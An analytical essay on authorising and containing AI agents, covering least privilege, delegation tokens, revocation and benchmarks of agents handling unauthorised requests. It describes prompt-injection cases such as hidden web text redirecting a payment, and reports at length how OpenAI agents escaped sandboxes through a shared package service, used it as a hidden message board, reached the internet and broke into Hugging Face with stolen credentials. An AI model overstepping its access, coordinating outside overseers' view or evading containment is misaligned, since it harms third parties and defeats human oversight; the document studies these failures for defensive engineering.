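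One option is to keep the old permissions and add any new ones. The agent could then still post comments while reading the whole thread, so a hidden instruction could make it post in the user's name. Over a long session, it would collect about as many permissions as a role has. Another option is to clear the context and write a fresh policy. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the agent forgets everything it has learned.

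The remaining option is to let a model update the policy as the agent works. *Progent* (2025) sets a policy based on the user's request, then uses a model to decide whether each tool result calls for a change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to loosen the restrictions.

In the GitLab case, the second request makes sense on its own, so a policy writer that reads only the user's messages can withdraw access to the comment box without any loss. If the user had instead written "now summarise the one it depends on", those messages would not identify the issue, because its number appears only on a page that a stranger may have edited.

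Software can at least distinguish updates that only remove permissions from updates that add some. Removing permissions is safe in the sense that it cannot allow anything the old policy forbade. Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each update changes an agent's overall privileges. This calculation would show the user that the agent is about to gain access to issue 812, but not whether 812 is the right issue.

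### Harmless permissions in harmful combinations

As Tallam points out, permitted steps can add up to a leak, which is a second difficulty for least privilege. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside server.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes two versions of the problem. In gatekeeping, an agent cannot open the sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access, so a review of what the agent can read would miss this power. In composition, an agent's reach depends on other agents it can influence, for instance by writing to a file they read. Something similar happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents in separate sandboxes passed messages to each other through the package service because they could all read from and write to it.

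Parisel proposes adding a second principle to least privilege, which he calls least autonomy. It limits how far across an organisation an agent's power can stretch. To measure this, he arranges the organisation's resources in a tree, like folders on a computer. For actions *a* and *b* on two different resources, let *D* be the depth of the smallest folder that contains both, with the whole organisation at depth 0. Their "blast radius" is

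*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* / 2²ᴰ⁺¹

where *F* runs from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources. Two actions within one small team are close together, and each level up the tree multiplies the distance by four. Two actions on the same resource are at distance zero.

The next step is to measure influence between agents. If agent U can write to something that agent V can read, U's influence on V is the largest blast radius between anything U can write and anything V can read. Influence at or above a threshold θ counts as a link. Parisel then treats each agent as if it could perform the actions of every agent it can reach through links. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

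- No agent's combined actions include two that are further apart than a budget τ.
- The organisation has authorised every link.
- No linked agents can exploit an approval or join areas that the organisation wants to keep apart.

A small invented company shows how this works. Its Office division has a salary file in one folder and a notes file in another, and its Website division has a public page. Let *F* be 1.75 for the salary file and 1 for everything else, and take Parisel's own example settings, θ = 0.21875 and τ = 0.5. The distances are:

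- salary file to public page: 1.75 / 2 = 0.875
- salary file to notes file: 1.75 / 8 ≈ 0.219
- notes file to public page: 1 / 2 = 0.5

An agent that can read the salaries and edit the public page has a blast radius of 0.875, so it correctly fails. The same work can be split between two agents that are each within budget. A payroll agent reads the salaries and writes only the notes file, and a web agent reads only the notes file and edits the page. Because of these restrictions, the influence between them is calculated as zero and there is no link. The system therefore passes, even though the payroll agent can copy the salaries into the notes and the web agent can publish them.

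This looks like a serious gap, because the result depends on whether the salaries are passed in a message or in a file. If the two agents could message each other directly, the theory's comparison would cover everything they can do and give 0.875, so the system would fail. Parisel deliberately sets the distance at a shared file to zero and leaves the handover to local access controls, but a local reviewer would see only two agents using a notes file. Applying the rule for messages to shared files would close the gap, but somebody would probably have to authorise many more links.

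The gatekeeping case in Parisel's worked example has the same weakness. One agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before approving the first agent's access to a release. This counts as a link under the theory only because the second agent can also read a deployment policy in another division. Without that unrelated permission, the first agent could mislead the second just as easily, but the measured influence would be about 0.055, a quarter of the threshold, so it would not count as a link.

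Parisel acknowledges other limits. The theory ignores the order of actions and assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it. A security engineer has to supply the tree, the sensitivity labels, the approval relations and both thresholds. The only test is the worked example, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise in a real company.

### An old result about leaking rights

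This difficulty predates agents. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way someone named O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one has to check O'Hara's permissions, whether he can change the permissions on the file, whether he can change who may change them, and so on.

A year later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer questions of this kind for every system. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists rights, such as the right to read. The table is changed by a fixed set of commands, each of which checks for certain rights and then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. One command might let the owner of a file give a colleague the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands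 puts it in a cell that did not already have it.

The proof shows that such a table can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each row stands for one cell of the machine's tape, the rights in that row record the symbol written there, and the commands reproduce the machine's moves. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide for every system whether a right will leak.

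The question is easier to answer for restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they thought such systems too limited to be interesting. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size. If a system cannot create new rows or columns, an algorithm can always answer the question, but doing so probably takes exponential time.

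The theorem therefore rules out a universal checker for agents' permissions, but not a checker for one company's tools, provided the company keeps its rules for granting rights simple. The theorem also doesn't cover leaks like the one in the salary example, where the salaries get out even though no agent gains a new right.

### Policies written for each task

The most developed replacement for a fixed list of permissions is a formal policy that software writes by translating instructions in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the translation as correct if the instructions and the policy agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

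Software can check narrower properties of the rules. In *ActGov* (2026), a model only drafts the rules, using tool descriptions and records of normal tasks and successful attacks. A solver then searches for cases that expose a gap or a conflict. Such checks are useful, but proving that the rules are consistent does not show that they match what the user meant.

Results are best where an organisation already has written rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) translates such rules into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tests each tool call against them. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded agents made none, with no significant change in how many tasks they completed. Agents recovered from 48 blocked actions when they were told which rule they had broken and given a hint, compared with 34 after a bare refusal.

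*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for access rules. On a medical benchmark, its policies covered substantially more of the written rules than earlier hand-coded policies did. So it may soon take much less work to write policies, a task that has caused many security projects to fail.

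*NOMOS* (2026), which also compiles written rules into checks on tool calls, distinguishes between systems that take their policy from a document and systems that take it from the user's task. A shop's refund rules are the same for every customer, so the shop can pay someone to review the compiled checks once. Least privilege is harder to ensure for an open-ended agent, because it needs a new policy for each request and hardly anyone will review those policies.

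Noyan's experiment is the best measurement of the harder case. He used 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments, each labelled with which of 15 permissions the task needed. He trained a small language model on 500 of them to predict the permissions and tested it on the other 100. Limiting permissions by department alone cut risk-weighted exposure by 27.9 per cent compared with giving an agent every permission. Adding the per-task predictions increased the reduction to 84.4 per cent.

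That is a large gain, but the figure also includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of tasks, compared with 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku granted an unnecessary permission in 42 per cent of tasks, compared with 23 per cent for the small model. Noyan decided before the experiment that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both criteria at any setting.

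The test was also fairly easy. The permissions were broad, such as reading the database or reading email, and none was as narrow as access to the comment box on issue 745. The classifier read a complete description of each task before the agent started work. Noyan warns that if an attacker can tamper with the description, the classifier will grant too much access.

Better models will probably reduce these errors, so for tasks that a user can describe in advance, the problem seems to lie in the mechanism rather than the principle of least privilege. *SkillScope* (2026) supports this. It examines add-on skills for agents and identifies actions that exceed what a given task needs, with precision and recall of about 93 per cent. But when an agent discovers what it needs by doing the work, no prediction made at the start can be right, and the principle itself gives the policy writer very little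 guidance.

### Asking for less autonomy

OWASP, a community best known for its lists of common web security flaws, published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a real incident for six of them. It also says that leaked credentials have let agents act far outside their intended scope, but gives no example. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's principle of "least agency" as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

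Least agency adds something to least privilege, because two agents with identical permissions can differ in how many steps they take before a person looks at the results. But the organisation that deploys the agent has to decide how much autonomy is the minimum, and neither the launch post nor TechRepublic's account offers a unit for measuring autonomy or an estimate of how much less useful an agent becomes when it is limited. The principle also assumes that tasks are "bounded", which leaves out the hardest case, where the task is not fixed in advance. Least agency is sensible advice, but as it stands nobody could test whether a system complies with it.

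Models in two recent benchmarks did not reliably distinguish authorised requests from unauthorised ones, although agents could perhaps learn to restrain themselves. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) gave 11 model configurations pairs of office tasks, one authorised and one not, and the best configuration handled both tasks correctly in 59.8 per cent of pairs. In most violations, the agent read protected records before checking whether the request was legitimate. *SudoBench* (2026) found that models given information about who had authorised what refused about 91 per cent of unauthorised requests, but carried out only 54 to 58 per cent of authorised ones.

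In a follow-up on 12 tasks in *DEPUTYBENCH*, the researchers told the models which checks to perform, but not how the checks would turn out. Success rose from 31–86 per cent to 97–100 per cent. The models could apply a rule once they had it, but did not anticipate needing it. This is a decent argument for writing explicit policies even for capable models.

Training can help too. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model with a penalty for using more authority than a task required. The model then overstepped in 0.79 per cent of attempts, down from 4.56 per cent, and completed more tasks. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run completed about 98 per cent of tasks safely, and the other two about 86 per cent.

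Tu and Tu present this as an extra layer, not a replacement for permission checks or sandboxes. Their method also needs a label for each training task saying how much authority is sufficient. Somebody can supply that label for a synthetic task, but nobody knows what it should be for an open-ended one.

### Rules about sequences

Preventing harmful combinations of actions requires rules that cover more than one action. *ToolGuardian* lets a security team write rules about what tools do, what the task is and which effects must not occur together. It tests these rules in only 20 scenarios, some with a single action and some with several.

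Noyan derived a list of banned permission combinations from the invented company's written policy. The bans added no measurable benefit when the classifier was working. When it was not, they removed between 11.5 and 13.6 per cent of the exposure in three departments, but they also blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks.

A support agent that looks up an order and emails the customer has read a database and contacted an outsider, which is also what a data thief does. Noyan concludes that bans on such combinations need finer permissions and have to be enforced while the agent works, when software can track the order of its actions. But the support agent and the thief act in the same order, so a rule that distinguishes them has to consider whose data is in the email and who will receive it, as information flow control does.

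## Identity and delegated authority

Permissions belong to particular people or programs, so a system has to establish who or what is making a request before it can decide whether to allow it. The first step is called authentication and the second authorisation. When a customer logs in to her bank with a password, the bank authenticates her, and its authorisation rules then stop her from opening anyone else's account.

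Agents depend heavily on delegation, in which one party authorizes another to act on its behalf within stated limits. Delegation is easy to confuse with impersonation, in which the second party acts under the first party's name. For example, a manager delegates by getting an assistant a company card in the assistant's name, with a spending limit. If the manager instead reads out their own card number, the assistant can impersonate them. The purchases still go through, but the statement records them as the manager's.

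### How systems identify people and programs

People normally have user accounts, while programs often have service accounts, which belong to software rather than to a person. Many programs authenticate with an API key, a long secret string that a developer creates once and stores where the program can read it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can use it. The key also tends to give access to everything the service offers.

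OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf, is more careful. When a user connects a scheduling app to her online calendar, it works roughly like this:

1. The app sends her to the calendar company's own login page, so the app never sees her password.
2. She logs in, and the page lists what the app wants to do, such as reading her appointments.
3. If she agrees, the calendar company issues the app an access token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions and expires after a set time.
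4. The app attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks it before responding.

A user can cancel an OAuth token without changing her password. Booth, Fisher and colleagues note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation. OAuth's assumptions therefore matter a good deal for agents.

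According to a draft framework submitted to the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, OAuth and similar protocols assume that a person logs in through a browser or phone app at the start of a session and supervises what follows. Service accounts assume a fixed program whose needs an administrator can work out before switching it on. Both also assume that the role is stable and that consent leads to action in a single step. For example, a user agrees that an app may read her calendar, and the app reads it.

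Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, place AI agents on a spectrum between human and machine, because an agent uses a person's permissions and follows that person's instructions but makes its own decisions along the way. They cite a survey of more than 900 executives and practitioners in which only 22 per cent of teams treated agents as entities with their own identities, and 45.6 per cent still relied on shared API keys for authentication between agents. Industry surveys like this deserve some caution, since the ones they collect put the number of machine identities per human anywhere from 17 to 144 and evidently don't all measure the same thing. It is still plausible that many teams share keys, because that is often the quickest way to get an agent working.

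### One payment, three log entries

Suppose that Nadia asks agent A, her employer's assistant, to book her a trip to Lisbon for no more than £600. Agent A delegates the flight purchase to agent B, which another company runs. Agent B uses a payment tool to pay an airline £540. The contents of the payment tool's log depend on the credential that B presents.

| | Shared service account | Nadia's own token | Token that names every link |
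|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | "travel-service" paid £540 | Nadia paid £540 | Agent B paid £540 for agent A, which was acting for Nadia |
| Permission behind it | Any payment the account can make | Any payment Nadia can make | One flight, up to £550, before 6 pm |
| Who authorised the payment | Anyone who uses the account | Nadia, apparently | Nadia authorised A to book the trip, and A authorised B to buy the flight |
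| How to revoke it | Change the account's key, which stops everyone's bookings | Cancel Nadia's token, which stops everything that uses it | Cancel the link from A to B, and A can carry on |

With the shared account, the credential is genuine, but the log doesn't show whether Nadia, a colleague or an attacker was behind the payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. At each handover, an agent may summarise the task or pass on only part of it. Eventually a sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. Investigators could still search A's and B's logs for a matching time and amount, if both companies kept logs and were willing to share them.

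Using Nadia's own token may well be worse, even though it puts a human name in the log. Nadia did not make the payment, and if she disputes it, nobody can tell from the log whether she or an agent acted. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. The token also lets B, which is run by a company Nadia has never dealt with, make any payment she could make herself.

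A token that identifies every party in the delegation chain takes more work to produce. Nadia logs in and grants agent A permission to book this trip for up to £600. When agent A delegates the flight booking to agent B, it asks an authorisation server for a new token instead of handing over its own. The new token identifies all three parties and covers a single flight costing up to £550. The payment tool checks the server's signature and the token's limits before it pays.

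Even then, the log does not show that Nadia authorised this airline or this flight. She approved a goal and a limit, A chose the contractor, and B chose the airline. She may not have wanted to approve anything more. Who is legally liable if the flight turns out to be fake is a separate question.

### Narrowing the permission at each handover

Tallam calls such a chain a composite principal and gives a simple rule for it. If *K*ᵢ is the set of permissions held at one link of the chain, then the next link must satisfy

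*K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ

So A cannot give B any permission that A lacks, even if an attacker has taken control of A. In Tallam's design, each permission also has its own expiry time. B's permission to pay could lapse after ten minutes, while its permission to look up the booking lasts until the trip.

One way to enforce the rule is a kind of token called a macaroon, which *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) considers a natural fit for delegation chains. With a macaroon, A can narrow the permission itself without going back to a server. The payment company starts with a secret key *k* and computes a code for the token:

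*s*₀ = *H*(*k*, identifier)

*H* is a keyed hash function, which nobody can feasibly compute without the key or run backwards. To add a restriction *r*₁, such as "no more than £550", A uses the current code as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *r*₁)

A then gives B the token with *r*₁ and *s*₁ but keeps *s*₀ to itself. B can add a further restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove the £550 limit, because that would require recovering *s*₀ from *s*₁. The payment company knows *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check that the final code matches.

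A plain macaroon does not name the agents that handled it. The Agent Identity Protocol, a recent proposal, adds their names and evidence of how each permission derives from the one before. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports that the protocol's test software rejected all 600 attempted attacks and verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds, so speed, at least, does not seem to be an obstacle.

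OAuth can also record a delegation chain. An extension called Token Exchange lets a program swap one token for another that shows who is acting for whom. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that nested entries in the token can name each acting party, and that another field limits who may act for whom. Tallam's architecture paper is therefore too harsh in saying that OAuth does not natively represent the chain.

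Both papers agree that the more serious limitation is that recording a chain does not reduce the permissions passed along it. A program requests the permissions it wants when it swaps tokens, and the standard does not ensure that they are fewer than the previous link held. Agent B could be allowed to spend £5,000 when A was allowed only £600. The standard also tells services to treat earlier actors in the chain as background information when they decide on access. A company can program its authorisation server to refuse requests for more permissions than the previous link held, but it has to add that check itself.

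The subset rule also has a loophole: A can pass all its permissions to B and still comply, because a set is a subset of itself. The rule then provides no protection. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop later agents from widening a permission, but the choice of what to pass on may still depend on a model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats it as an open question how to describe a task precisely enough for software to enforce and clearly enough for the user to understand. The problem of applying least privilege to open-ended tasks therefore recurs at every handover.

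### Taking authority back

Suppose that Nadia's manager cancels the trip ten minutes after she asks for it, before B has paid. Tallam describes three times at which a system could check whether a permission still holds:

- If it checks only at the start, B buys the flight, because the permission was valid when Nadia made her request.
- If it checks at every access, the payment tool refuses. Agent A may already have booked a hotel, though, and somebody then has to cancel it.
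- If it checks only before delivering the result, Nadia never receives the itinerary, but the money has gone.

Tallam treats when to check as a matter of policy. For payments, checking at every access seems clearly best. Checking at the end makes sense only when the agent's work has no effect until someone receives it.

Many services accept any token with a valid signature without checking with the issuer each time, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. If an agent takes *v* actions per second and its token has *T* seconds left, it can take up to *v* × *T* actions after someone withdraws its authority. In fifteen minutes, a person who clicks once every ten seconds could take 90 actions, while an agent that makes ten calls a second could take 9,000.

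Tallam cites a proposal by Parakhin to limit tokens by number of uses. After *n* operations the agent has to renew its permission, so it can take at most *n* unauthorised actions however fast it works. Parakhin's analysis found that this allowed 120 times fewer unauthorised operations than expiry times did. However, it requires more frequent checks, and a slow agent might keep an unused allowance for weeks, so a sensible system would probably set both a use limit and an expiry time.

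Canceling a delegation is more complicated when agents are shared. Agent B may also be booking flights for Nadia's colleague Omar. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA, which treats delegations as a graph and can cancel a single link. If Nadia's link is canceled, B keeps its access as long as an independent path, such as Omar's, is still valid.

B can now reach the payment tool on Omar's authority while it still has Nadia's half-finished booking in its notes. If B uses Omar's permission to buy Nadia's flight, it becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Hardy's remedy still works here. For each job, B should have to present the permission that came with it. If an attacker has taken over B, the company needs to cancel B's entire identity, not just one link.

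### Conceptual gaps and unbuilt ones

In *Authorization Propagation*, Tallam argues that even a complete fix for prompt injection would leave the separate problem of keeping permissions correct as agents delegate, fetch data and combine results. Role-based access control cannot express a rule such as "this agent may open this dataset only when it is working for this user on this task". Relationship-based systems, such as Google's Zanzibar, come closer because they store permissions as a graph of who is connected to what. But their designers had people and fixed resources in mind, and these systems keep a delegation in force after the task ends.

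Tallam also reports failures on a working business platform that involved no attacker. A gateway was meant to confine each session to one shared workspace. When it failed to link a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to a general login, which let the user reach material outside the workspace. Another component reported success even when the link had failed. The engineers fixed the gateway by making it refuse the request whenever the link failed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in 1975 as the principle of fail-safe defaults, so these bugs are better evidence for careful engineering than for a new theory of access.

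Kurtz and Krawiecka make the stronger claim that an administrator who sets an agent's permissions in advance has to grant too much or too little. They base this on the familiar difficulty that nobody can specify an agent's work beforehand ("You can no longer draw the flow chart"), and add that an agent may start several sub-agents that each need different access.

This is right about permissions that administrators set in advance. But Kurtz and Krawiecka themselves recommend just-in-time access, in which the system grants a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it afterwards. Their remedy keeps authentication and authorisation and changes only when permissions are granted and withdrawn.

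So most of the gaps seem to need engineering rather than new concepts. Tallam says that signed token chains, permissions derived from the task, and use-based limits each solve part of the problem, and that "the gap is integration". *Delegation Without Trust* similarly describes the individual standards as mature and asks whether they can work together to govern untrusted agents. They may not, since combining mechanisms could introduce new failures.

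The Decentralized Identity Foundation draws on earlier work by Marc Stiegler, who identified seven features of everyday sharing that online systems do not fully support. These include delegating without undue delay and sharing only part of one's permissions. In the foundation's view, people managed without these features until agents based on language models arrived.

Some gaps are more fundamental. According to Tallam, there is still no general way to tell whether a combination of permitted data reveals something forbidden, a problem that predates AI. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that an audit trail can record what an agent did but not why.

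*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) raises the further problem of what to do when a permitted action produces something new. The airline might respond to B's payment by opening a customer account with a voucher in it. Nadia never delegated authority over that account, because it did not exist when she made her request. A default rule that the account belongs to her would probably settle this case, but someone has to write that rule.

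There is still little research on these questions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of work on agents that write software, found only two papers on identity and delegation.

### The official line from NIST

In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project to show how existing identity standards and commercially available products can work for agents. The standards include OAuth, SPIFFE (which gives running programs cryptographic identities) and SCIM (which automates creating and removing identities across systems).

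Much of the concept paper consists of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as its task, how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action, and how an organisation can establish least privilege if it cannot fully predict what the agent will need to do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

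The August post draws on those comments and is more definite. Fisher and Galluzzo write that many of the problems are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". People give agents their passwords, store long-lived keys in plain text, grant very broad access and run agents under their own computer accounts. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it, and they accept that the standards will need to evolve. They also promised a follow-up on principles for durable design, and on October 27 NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Harold Booth and three co-authors.

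This position is convincing for agents inside one company. A team that shares one API key among its agents could fix that now with existing products. The US government still lacks a unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies, according to Doug Cossa, an official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The position is weaker for Nadia's trip because the concept paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project, and agent B could easily be one. Fisher and Galluzzo concede that consumer services are harder too, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

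A reader from Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, commented on the post that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it, including their staff, servers and keys, and that these weaknesses accumulate as a chain of agents crosses organisations. The objection is fair, although Hushmesh has an interest in making it. The *Balkanization* review describes a similar formal result, that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

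### What OAuth and the IETF are adding

Several extensions to OAuth already supply parts of the token that Nadia's payment needs:

- Resource indicators tie a token to a named service, so that B cannot use a payment token to read her email.
- Rich Authorization Requests replace a broad label such as "payments" with details such as the payee and the maximum amount.
- DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

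Work on the whole delegation chain is less advanced. Transaction Tokens, which NIST's August post describes as still exploratory, would carry the details of the original authorisation through a series of calls and help to narrow that authorisation along the way. Another project, WIMSE, deals with the identities of programs that work across several systems. A separate proposal would extend OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, so that services can check an agent's delegation chain.

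*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that a previously proposed OAuth token for delegating authority to agents transfers that authority securely but does not cover agents that delegate to other agents. The paper's own design adds a scope, such as a project, and an agent can reach a resource only during a session within that scope.

According to Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* (2026), no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. Getting a standard adopted may be as hard as designing one, because a payment company can't understand the terms in a travel agent's token unless both use the same vocabulary. A full delegation chain also shows the payment company which contractors Nadia's employer uses, which the employer might prefer to keep private.

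### A correctly identified agent can still be misled

Suppose everything works and B carries a fresh token that names every link. While looking for flights, B reads a web page with hidden text saying that the airline now takes payment through a different account. The account belongs to an attacker, and B sends the £540 there. Every signature is valid, the amount is within the limit, and the log is accurate. Tallam acknowledges that manipulating what agents read can subvert even a system with perfect authorisation.

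The log would help investigators trace the payment straight to B. A token restricted to a named payee would have blocked the payment, but finding a payee was part of B's job. One reader of NIST's August post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

Ordinary software can also cause harm when its identity is genuine and its actions are authorized. Kurtz and Krawiecka's most expensive example of an ungoverned machine identity is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost an estimated $5.4 to $10 billion. However, the software involved was genuine and had permission to update customers' computers. The outage happened because the update was faulty. Stronger credentials would not have prevented it, but releasing the update to a few machines first might have limited the damage.

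## Containment when the program inside looks for a way out

If a correctly identified agent can still cause harm, the remaining protection is to limit how far the harm spreads. Security engineers call this containment, and they rely on five practices:

- Isolation means running a program in a compartment, or sandbox, with its own files and memory and no access to the rest of the machine. A container is a light sandbox that shares the machine's operating system with other containers. A virtual machine has an operating system of its own and is harder to escape.
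- Network separation means dividing a network into segments and blocking traffic between them, except along approved routes.
- Zero trust means trusting no request because of where it comes from. A request from inside head office has to pass the same checks as one from a café.
- Monitoring means recording activity and alerting someone when it looks wrong.
- Incident response is what people do after the alert.

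Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces NIST's guidance on incident response to 1991. The 2012 edition of NIST's main guide divided incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. NIST reorganised the guide in 2025. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a consultant's blog post, criticises plans built on the four phases for assuming "a human adversary" who steals a password, moves through the network and leaves traces.

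Engineers who design containment usually assume that a contained program's faults are accidental or that an outsider is steering it. A buggy program that contacts the wrong server won't look for another route if the first is blocked. A program under an attacker's control gets no new orders once the attacker's connection is cut. Anderson's 1972 panel planned for hostile programs, but it assumed a hostile user was behind each one. An agent that looks for ways around a barrier so it can finish its task fits neither case.

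### What happened at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents put these assumptions to an unplanned test when they escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the public detail comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August. The report is OpenAI's account of its own failure, though the company had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings.

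OpenAI trained and tested models in containers. Agents often need to install software, so the company hosted a copy of Artifactory, a commercial service that fetches software packages from the internet and stores them. Many containers used the same credential to reach it.

The trouble began in training, with tasks that agents had no proper way to complete. On May 12 an agent that needed a protein database file it couldn't reach left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. They didn't have to exploit a vulnerability, because the shared credential let them write files.

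By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. At about the same time, an internal team noticed activity on the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

The next stage took place in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the filters that protect its public products, to measure the models' full ability. On June 26, agents in the test made themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

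Heavy agent activity continued for another week and caused Artifactory to fail late on July 4. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service without the shared credential and with the known flaw blocked. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

On July 8 agents got back on the internet through flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI had not known about, and they soon had a new message board. Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. One found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. From July 11 to 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one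 worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 and blamed an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

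OpenAI's own alert, on July 19, was about agents attacking its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that those agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began, through the alert about its own internal systems.

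| Safeguard | What happened | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents in separate runs exchanged notes, tools and credentials | Their sandboxes could all write to the same package service |
| Network separation | Controls refused an agent a direct connection to the internet, so it went through Artifactory | Artifactory had its own route to the internet, and unknown flaws |
| Zero trust | Artifactory accepted requests from agents that were using it as a message board | With a shared credential, it could not tell one run from another |
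| Monitoring | Alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all concerned OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI mostly monitored models' reasoning during coding work, not research runs |
| Incident response | Staff let the run continue in June and resumed testing in July | The leaders in charge did not know how significant the message board was |

### Old advice that OpenAI did not follow

Much of this looks like an ordinary security failure. Engineers have long advised against sharing credentials, relying on a single barrier, or leaving a suspicious process running. Vuksan (2026), in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain (the outside packages and services that programs depend on) and had little to do with how capable the models are. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that least privilege, isolation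 and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise points companies deploying agents to established measures such as sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring.

The old advice would have helped, but some parts much more than others. Separate credentials would have made the first message board harder to build and each agent easier to trace. But they would not have been enough, because OpenAI removed the shared credential in the rebuild and agents still reached the internet again less than two days after the new service came online.

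Independent safeguards look more promising. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect. A second barrier between Artifactory and the internet, allowing connections only to a short list of package sites, might well have stopped the agent's next attempt.

OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by halting the run on June 27 and keeping its cybersecurity tests off until it understood the message board, because the agents would then not have been running in July. It had also missed an earlier chance in May, when the internal team noticed the board.

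The US National Security Agency's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) supports the old advice from the defender's side. The agency says it validated standard measures, including patching software quickly and dividing up networks, against AI-generated attack plans. That is encouraging, but a fixed plan is an easier test than a group of agents that revise their plan for three days and share what they learn.

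### An intruder that the company restarts

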